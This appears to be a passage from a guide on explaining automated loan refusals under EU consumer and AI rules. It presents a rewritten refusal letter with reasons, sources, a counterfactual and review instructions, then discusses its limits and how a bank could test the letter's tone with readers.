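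*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that companies should give explanations without waiting for a request and should link them to the right to complain. The AI Act lets people complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), but an applicant who wants the bank to correct a debt ratio needs a review by the bank.

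### The loan refusal, rewritten

The following version assumes that the model made the decision alone and that the bank offers a review by a member of staff. The bank would fill in the details in square brackets.

> Dear [name],
>
> We have declined your loan application. We are sorry, as we know this may be disappointing.
>
> An automated credit check made this decision. It refused the loan for three reasons:
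>
> 1. Your debt payments take 48% of your monthly income. We calculated this from your payslips and your credit report.
> 2. You have missed two payments. Your credit report shows them in [month] and [month].
> 3. You have been in your current job for seven months, according to your application form.
>
> If your debt payments had taken 38% of your income, and everything else had been the same, the check would have approved the loan.
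>
> Please compare these facts with your own records. If something is wrong, or if you disagree with the decision, you can ask for a review by [date]. Call [number] or use the form at [address]. A member of our lending team will look at your case and can change the decision. They will write to you with their reasons within 14 days.
>
> If the mistake is in your credit report, you can also ask [agency] to correct it. You can get a free copy of the report from [contact details].
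>
> Yours sincerely,
> [name of bank]

The apology is one sentence long and does not imply that the bank made a mistake. The reasons include the same figures as the neutral letter, and each now has a source the applicant can check. The request to look for errors comes before any mention of help. The letter contains no advice about future applications, which could go in a separate leaflet.

The rewrite also adds claims. The 38% figure is invented for this example, and a real bank would have to find the true one by rerunning its model with only that input changed. If an officer had confirmed the refusal, the letter would have to include that. The reviewer must also be able to change the decision in practice, as promised, because if staff always rejected appeals, the letter would be more misleading than the neutral one.

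In the United States, the bank would add its address, the notice about discrimination, the name and address of the relevant federal agency, and the required disclosures about the credit report and any credit score it used. These can follow the signature so that they don't separate the reasons from the instructions for requesting a review.

To test the tone alone, the bank should compare this letter with a version that omits the apology and other courtesies but keeps the same reasons, sources and review instructions. If 60% of volunteers who read the plain version appeal against a wrong refusal, the bank would need about 175 readers per version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 45% among readers of the original letter. It would also need further groups to read correct refusals, to find out whether the wording changes the number of unnecessary appeals.
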